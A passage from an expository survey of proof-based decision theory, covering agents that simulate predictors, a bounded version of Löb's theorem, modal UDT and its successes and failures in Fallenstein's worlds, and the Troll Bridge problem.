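| 3 | P()=1 exactly when A()=1 | lines 1 and 2, the code of P() |
| 4 | A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 | line 3, the code of U() |

The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in N, so for large N it fits within the agent's limit. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 1,001,000, so it takes only the opaque box and gets the million. It has stronger axioms than before, but it also has to decide without knowing the forecast, so line 4 is the best promise it can find.

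The contrast doesn't require one search to be limited and the other unlimited. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* mentions a version with two limited searches, one much longer than the other, and uses a version in which the two sides have oracles of different strengths.

### Replies to the problem

Several readers of the 2011 post rejected the set-up. One thought it contradicted itself, because it treats the forecast as depending on the agent's choice when the predictor reasons, but as fixed when the agent reasons. Another objected that the predictor's extra axiom was an unfair advantage. The agent can't have an equivalent axiom about the predictor, because both systems would then be inconsistent. But without its extra axiom, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent does.

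An exchange under *A model of UDT without proof limits* discusses a predictor that uses the agent's own proof system, S. If the predictor found a short proof of "A()=1", the agent could find it too, derive "A()≠2", and return 2 under step 2 of its algorithm, which would make "A()=1" false. So if S is sound, the predictor never finds such a proof and the box stays empty. Slepnev replied that the predictor in his formulation has a stronger system, in which some sentences have short proofs that they lack in S. He added that the agent with the limit 10^L still fails the problem.

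Someone else asked what happens if the agent proves that relying on any proof longer than N brings only $1,000. The answer was that the harm comes from acting on the long proof, not from generating it, but that the decision theories of the time could not make an agent ignore a proof it had found.

Vladimir_Nesov suggested in 2012 that the agent should avoid learning the forecast too soon. The predictor would try to prove that the agent takes one box, and forecast both boxes if it failed. The agent would take both boxes if it could prove, within a small number of steps M, that the forecast was one box. No proof that short can then exist, by the reasoning behind the chicken rule. The agent might still prove quickly that the forecast is one box *if* it takes one box, and act on that.

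Wei Dai objected that a powerful agent will always find the proof that simulates the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before its search gets that far, and that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should keep itself from predicting. Nesov had no full answer, but he suggested that it might be good for the agent to keep itself from predicting all sorts of facts, as long as they stay predictable given its own decision. He left it as an open problem to prove that his agent and predictor both succeed.

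### The limited predictor problem

Also in 2012, Slepnev worked on a related problem that he could partly solve, and gave Dai much of the credit. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent instead of searching for proofs about it:

```
def P():
    run A() for at most N steps
    if A() has returned an action:
        return that action
    return 2
```

If A() finishes within N steps, then P()=A(). This is the lemma from the version of Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor, with an added condition on the agent's running time. The agent can't learn the forecast by tracing P() before it decides, because a successful run of P() contains the agent's entire run.

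The agent with an oracle and the chicken rule does well here. Its oracle calls return at once, so S can prove an upper bound on the agent's running time. If N is above that bound, S proves that the forecast is correct and the agent takes one box.

Without an oracle, the agent can fail for what Slepnev called a simple but surprising reason. Suppose N is a large number with no pattern, so specifying it requires writing out its digits. In binary this takes about log₂ N digits, and a proof about the world has to include them because it quotes the world program. An agent that tries every text needs more than N steps to find a proof of that length. If N has 100 binary digits, N is below 2^100, but there are already 2^100 binary texts of length 100. The predictor therefore stops before the agent reaches proofs long enough to state the problem.

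The agent can succeed if N is large but has a short definition. Slepnev's solution adapts the algorithm with the limit 10^L. The agent looks for promises that include a time limit, "if A()=a and A() runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then U()=u", where g(L) is a bound on how long the agent takes when its longest proof has length L. This agent solves every case where N is larger than g(L) for the length L of the intended proof.

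To search texts of length up to 10^L, the agent needs a number of steps that is doubly exponential in L. For L=1,000, that is about 10^(10^1000) steps. N=10^(10^(10^4)) is larger still, but it takes only about a dozen symbols to write.

A reader asked why the promise has to mention the running time, since the agent stays within the limit anyway. Slepnev wasn't sure the agent would find a proof if the promise didn't mention it. The reader tried to write such a proof, then conceded that it wasn't obviously short.

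Slepnev saw a more general idea in the solution. A program makes the "if" part of a promise true by returning an action, and it can also make other facts about itself true, such as how long it runs or how much memory it uses. It might decide to waste time if the world rewarded that. But the solution requires a predictor that can run longer than the agent. In "Agent simulates predictor" the agent can run longer than the predictor, so the original problem remained unsolved.

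### Löb's theorem for limited searches

Many arguments about proof-based agents use Löb's theorem, which does not account for the length of proofs. MIRI reported that some readers objected to earlier results on cooperation between programs for this reason and doubted that all the results would carry over to finite computations. Critch (2016) answered part of the objection with a version of the theorem for limited proof searches.

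The theorem is about a family of sentences P(k), one for each number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows with k:

> If S proves "for every k above some k₁, if P(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then P(k)", then S proves "for every k above some k₂, P(k)".

The limit f(k) has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, because a proof about a particular k has to include those digits.

Critch's theorem confirms the bad result for the agent that takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. Let k be the length limit of that agent's search, and let P(k) be "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()=2 implies U()=0" for the agent with that limit. S proves that if the search finds a proof of P(k), the agent takes the five and P(k) is true. By the theorem, S proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. One general proof covers all these values, and applying it to a particular k adds little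 more than the digits of k. For large k, the resulting proof fits within the agent's limit, so the agent finds it and takes the five.

The same method produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that look for proofs about each other. The journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, in which the programs sometimes reach mutual cooperation and never cooperate with a defector.

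The limit on proof length can change what an agent does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), the program CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof, in at most k characters, that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no proof fits in 10 characters, while CUPOD(10^9) finds a proof and defects. Two copies of CUPOD(k) with a large k defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. If each found a proof that the other defects, both would defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that they do find such proofs.

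The theorem doesn't settle whether Slepnev's agent with the limit 10^L is safe in every world. If that agent found a spurious promise in step 1 and then a short proof that this promise conflicts with the intended one, it would return an action that S had ruled out. S therefore can't simply prove that finding the promise would make it true, which is what the theorem requires. If the intended proof is too long for step 2, the question is open again, and the answer depends on which proof the agent finds first. Critch's theorem guarantees that certain proofs exist within a limit but doesn't determine the order in which they are found. CUPOD looks for a proof of only one sentence, so the order doesn't affect it.

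The theorem also does not solve "Agent simulates predictor". The agent has trouble there because it can prove what the forecast is, and guaranteeing that further proofs exist does not remove that ability.

It is also unclear how many of the results that allow proofs of any length have a version for limited proof length. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper on robust cooperation saying that nobody had yet proved such versions of its results. A year later, Critch and colleagues still didn't know whether existing results in logic were enough to construct limited versions of all the agents in that paper, though they called the work highly promising.

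## A world that pays according to what can be proved about the agent

In "Agent simulates predictor", the contents of the box depend on which proofs about the agent exist up to a certain length. Benja Fallenstein built a variant of the five-and-ten problem that has no length limit and no predictor. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays 0:

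```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    if PA proves "A()≠1":
        return 0
    return 10
```

Because PA is sound, it never proves "A()≠1" about an agent that takes action 1. So every agent that takes action 1, including the one-line program "return 1", gets 10, and U() never returns 0. But an agent that acts on proofs in PA takes action 2 and gets 5.

### The payoffs as formulas

Write a1 for "A()=1" and a2 for "A()=2". The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", and □ still means "PA proves". The three payoffs then correspond to three formulas:

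| Utility | Formula |
|---|---|
| 10 | a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1 |
| 5 | a2 |
| 0 | a1 ∧ □¬a1 |

The formula for 0 means that the agent takes action 1 and PA proves that it doesn't.

Formulas like these belong to GL, a logic of provability named after Gödel and Löb. GL adds □ to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Logics with operators such as □ are called modal, so Fallenstein's agent is called *modal UDT*. The agent runs the same search as Algorithm 1, with an oracle for PA. Here it tries the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in that order, checking action 1 before action 2 for each. Its default action is 1.

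This definition refers to the agent's own output, but only inside □, so the fixed point theorem of GL applies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each such definition has an equivalent formula without the self-reference, and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA does not prove the contradiction ⊥ and is therefore consistent.

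### Why the agent takes action 2

Let Q be the promise "A()=1 implies U()=0". PA can reason as follows:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA proves Q | assumption |
| 2 | A()=1 | assumption |
| 3 | PA proves "A()=2 implies U()=5" | the code of U() |
| 4 | PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10" or "A()=1 implies U()=5" | lines 2 and 3, the code of A() |
| 5 | PA proves "A()≠1" | lines 1 and 4, since U() returns only one number |
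| 6 | U()=0 | lines 2 and 5, the code of U() |
| 7 | Q | lines 2 to 6, dropping the assumption in line 2 |
| 8 | If PA proves Q, then Q | lines 1 to 7, dropping the assumption in line 1 |

Line 4 depends on the search order. Given line 3, the search stops no later than the promise of 5 for action 2, so the agent can return 1 only if it has found a promise of 10 or 5 for action 1.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q. If the agent took action 1, the utility would be 0 by Q, and U() returns 0 only if PA proves "A()≠1". PA would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible because PA is sound. The agent therefore takes action 2.

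An agent with an explicit chicken rule does the same. Once PA has proved Q, the agent's comparison of utilities favours the 5, so only the chicken rule could make it take action 1. But the chicken rule applies to action 1 only if PA proves "A()≠1", and in that case action 1 yields utility 0.

### Models in which the agent takes action 1

Fallenstein explains the result in terms of models. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all of its models. So when the agent looks for a promise about action 1, it is looking for a value that U() returns in every model where A()=1.

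The agent actually takes action 2, so the ordinary numbers are not one of these models. In some other models, an element beyond the ordinary numbers satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of A()≠1", although no real proof exists. "PA proves A()≠1" is true in such a model, so the agent's first check succeeds and it takes action 1. Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds". The agent judges action 1 only by models of this kind, and U() is 0 in all of them.

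GL gives a way to calculate this without writing out any proofs. The sentences here contain only □, ⊥ and the ordinary connectives once the self-reference is gone, so one can evaluate them on a row of levels numbered from 0. □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true at every level, and the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers if it is true at every level from some point on. This gives the following results for Fallenstein's world:

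| Level | First check that succeeds | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "A()=1 implies U()=10" | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | "A()=2 implies U()=10" | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | "A()=2 implies U()=5" | 2 | 5 |

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every sentence that begins with □ is true there, including "PA proves a contradiction". The agent takes action 1 only at that level. PA therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent.

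Q is true in every row, which confirms that PA proves it. PA doesn't prove "A()≠1", because that statement is false at level 0. So the proof of Q doesn't depend on a proof that the agent won't output 1.

### A unique promise that seems wrong

Fallenstein had proposed a test for whether a promise is informative. An action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the outcome follows if the agent takes the action, and doesn't prove that the agent avoids the action. If every action leads to some outcome, the agent and its world are *fully informative*. In that case, modal UDT always takes the action with the best promise.

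This world passes the test. Action 1 leads to utility 0 and action 2 leads to utility 5. PA proves no other utility for either action, because proving two different utilities for an action would rule that action out. The agent's choice even counts as optimal under the test. Fallenstein objects that action 1 should intuitively lead to 10.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the same objection with a simpler world. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 gives 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2.

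Suppose this agent takes action 1. Then PA proves the promise "A()=1 implies U()=10". PA also proves that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so it proves "A()=1", and therefore "U()=10" and its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the utility is 0. This whole argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0".

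The post calls the argument "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the argument goes from the action to the conclusion that the search succeeded. To work out the effects of an intervention with a causal diagram, people cut the arrows leading into the variable they change, so that they draw no conclusions about its causes. The post argues that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this cut.

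The post's title refers to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that a short proof of a consequence is a sign that the consequence is genuine, if any proof of the opposite is much longer. When the agent's search is limited, PA has a short proof that action 1 leads to 0, whose length grows only with the number of digits in the limit. PA also proves that action 1 leads to 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. Comparing proof lengths therefore favours the promise of 0.

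A later version, *Troll Bridge*, presents this as a story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets utility 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying off it, but if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that picks the action with the best provable utility proves that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

One commenter thought refusing to cross was sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The author replied that a chess player who dismisses a move as insane before working out where it leads may be avoiding it only because it looks insane, and it may look insane only because the player avoids it.

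The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when imagining a different action. If we hold the agent's code fixed, the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, so 0 is the right prediction. If we instead keep PA consistent, the code has to be different, and the payoff is 10. The second reading seems better for making a choice, because the agent has no influence over whether PA is consistent, and every program that takes action 1 in Fallenstein's world gets 10.

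*Troll Bridge* accepts that an agent limited to provable results can reasonably stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic version is harder to defend, because an agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh a small risk against a gain of 10. This agent follows the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule and otherwise maximises expected utility, staying off in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. Löb's theorem leads the agent to be certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it would stay off even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001.

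### A world that rewards consistency

In another of Fallenstein's examples, the promises at least show that something is missing. Action 1 yields utility 10 if PA is consistent, action 2 yields utility 10 if it isn't, and the utility is 0 otherwise. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 1.

Modal UDT can prove one promise in this world: if it outputs action 2, then utility is 0. The proof uses the agent's own code. If PA were inconsistent, every check would succeed, and the agent would return action 1, the action in its first check. PA can prove this conditional, so it also proves that if the agent outputs action 2, then PA is consistent and utility is therefore 0. Fallenstein wrote that modal UDT can't prove any promise here and has to take its default action. That is correct for proofs that use only the code of U(), because PA can't prove which action the world rewards.

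The levels show the same thing:

| Level | First check that succeeds | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "A()=1 implies U()=10" | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | "A()=2 implies U()=10" | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | "A()=1 implies U()=0" | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and above | "A()=2 implies U()=0" | 2 | 0 |

Action 2 yields utility 0 wherever the agent takes it, so PA proves the promise "if I output 2, then utility is 0". Action 1 yields 0 at level 0 and 10 at level 2, so PA proves no such promise about it. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 0, whatever its default action is.

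Fallenstein's main point still holds. Action 1 has no promise, so the world isn't fully informative, and we shouldn't expect the agent to do well in it. The result also depends on the order of the checks. If the agent checked action 2 first, the same reasoning would prove "A()=1 implies U()=10", and the agent would get a utility of 10.

### Worlds that punish one particular agent

Modal UDT can also do badly when its promises are right. A contributor called drnickbone argued in *Problematic Problems for TDT* that for each version of timeless decision theory there is a matching problem on which other agents do better. Fallenstein turned the idea into formulas and called the resulting worlds "evil". Here is one for modal UDT:

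```
def U():
    if A() == B():
        return 0
    return 10
```

B() returns whatever modal UDT would return in this world. If the agent is modal UDT, PA proves A()=B(), so each action has a promise of utility 0. The agent takes action 1, the first in its list, and gets 0, while the program "return 2" gets 10.

The world is fair in the sense that it treats any two agents with the same output alike. drnickbone asked whether such problems are fair, since they seem to reward irrationality, but noted that causal decision theorists make the same objection to Newcomb's problem.

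Fallenstein answers by distinguishing two ways to judge an agent. The first is to replace the agent with a different program and see whether that program does better. Modal UDT fails this test in its evil world. The second is to ask what the same agent would have got by acting differently. If modal UDT had returned 2, B() would also have returned 2, and the payoff would still have been 0. The promises describe this correctly, so the evil world is a less troubling example than the variant of five-and-ten.

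A comment on Fallenstein's work also pointed out that the program that beats modal UDT in an evil world does so by using information about what modal UDT does, which modal UDT itself hasn't derived. With that information, modal UDT could do equally well.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Fallenstein proved an optimality result along these lines. It applies to worlds that are *provably extensional*, which means PA proves that any two agents with the same output get the same utility. For each such world, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best available utility if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The proof is short:

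1. Let φ list the true utility of every action in this world, and let a be an action with the highest utility, u.
2. The utility provably depends only on the action, so the enlarged system proves "A()=a implies U()=u". The search therefore stops at this promise if it hasn't stopped earlier.
3. If it does stop earlier, the agent acts on another promise, which offers at least u. The enlarged system is sound because φ is true, so this promise is true of the action the agent takes.
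4. In either case, the agent gets at least u, and no agent can get more.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that the axiom can be weaker than a list of the answers. If the system can prove what some other decision theory does in the world and what utility it gets, modal UDT does at least as well as that theory. A comment there adds that φ can always be a consistency statement, meaning that PA doesn't prove a contradiction, or doesn't prove that PA proves one, and so on, up to some number of repetitions. Such an axiom removes the lowest levels. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

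In the evil world above, B() returns 1 at level 0, 2 at level 1, and 1 at every level from 2 up. An axiom that removes levels 0 and 1 lets the system prove B()=1. With this axiom, modal UDT proves that action 2 yields utility 10 and takes action 2. But adding the axiom creates a different agent with its own evil world, so no single axiom works in every world.

The theorem doesn't cover Fallenstein's variant of five-and-ten. Fallenstein suspected that this world isn't provably extensional but hadn't tried to prove it. Two programs show that it isn't. One always returns 1, and the other returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 if it isn't. Both actually return 1 and get 10. But PA can't rule out that it is consistent and proves its own inconsistency. In that case, both programs would still return 1, but PA would also prove that the second doesn't return 1, so the second would get 0. All agents with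 the same output get the same utility in this world, but PA can't prove it.

A stronger system helps here even without the theorem. If the agent adds the axiom "PA is consistent" while U() still tests provability in PA, the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The axiom rules out level 0, and for this agent action 1 gives 10 at every other level. But if U() tests provability in the agent's enlarged system, the agent again takes action 2 and gets 5.

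### When the payoff depends on a prediction

In some worlds, agents with the same output get different utilities. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, described two worlds that reward only predictable actions. In the first, the agent gets 10 if PA proves "A()=1", and in the second, it gets 10 if PA proves "A()=2". Otherwise it gets 0. The program "return 1" gets 10 in the first world and "return 2" gets 10 in the second, but no agent that learns about its world only through provability can get 10 in both.

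This is because every check such an agent makes succeeds at level 0, regardless of the world, so it takes the same action in both worlds. PA can't prove that it takes the other action in either world, so it gets 0 in the world that rewards the other action.

Giving the predictor a stronger system changes this result. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* notes that an agent can then win in both worlds by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. PA+100 is PA extended a hundred times, each time by adding the axiom that the previous system is consistent. But the post shows that a predictor with many more such axioms than the agent uses can still fail to predict a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger system after each failed search. In one world that gives utility according to such predictions, a program that always takes the same action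 does better than this agent.

### Why an undefined symbol doesn't settle the matter

Dmytry proposed hiding the agent's code and replacing each call to A() with an undefined symbol c. Fallenstein's world uses "A()" in two ways. In the test "A() == 2", it stands for a number, so c can replace it. In "PA proves 'A()≠1'", it is part of a quoted sentence, and whether PA proves that sentence depends on how A() works.

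Suppose the quoted sentence stays as it is. By the theorem on constants, a checker that uses PA proves a promise about c=1 only if PA proves what U() returns when 1 replaces the call outside the quotation. To prove that U() returns 10, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of "A()≠1", and therefore prove its own consistency, so the checker never finds the promise of 10. PA does prove the promise of 5 for action 2, so an agent that takes the best promise it finds gets 5, as modal UDT does. The earlier guarantee of a correct promise for each action relied on S being able to trace a run of the world program, but a test for the absence of a proof has no run to trace.

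Putting c inside the quotation as well changes the question to whether PA proves "c≠1". A consistent PA doesn't prove this, since it has no axiom that defines c. Action 1 then has a utility of 10, which a system with the axiom "PA is consistent" can prove. The number is right, but it follows from c being undefined in PA and not from a fact about the agent.

In LaVictoire's world, where U() returns 10 if PA proves "A()=1", the same replacement gives the wrong utility. PA never proves "c=1", so both actions appear to be worth 0. But modal UDT, which has access to its own code, gets 10. If PA proves the promise "A()=1 implies U()=10", the agent's first check succeeds and it takes action 1. PA can verify that it does, so PA proves "A()=1" and U() returns 10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove the promise, so the agent takes action 1.
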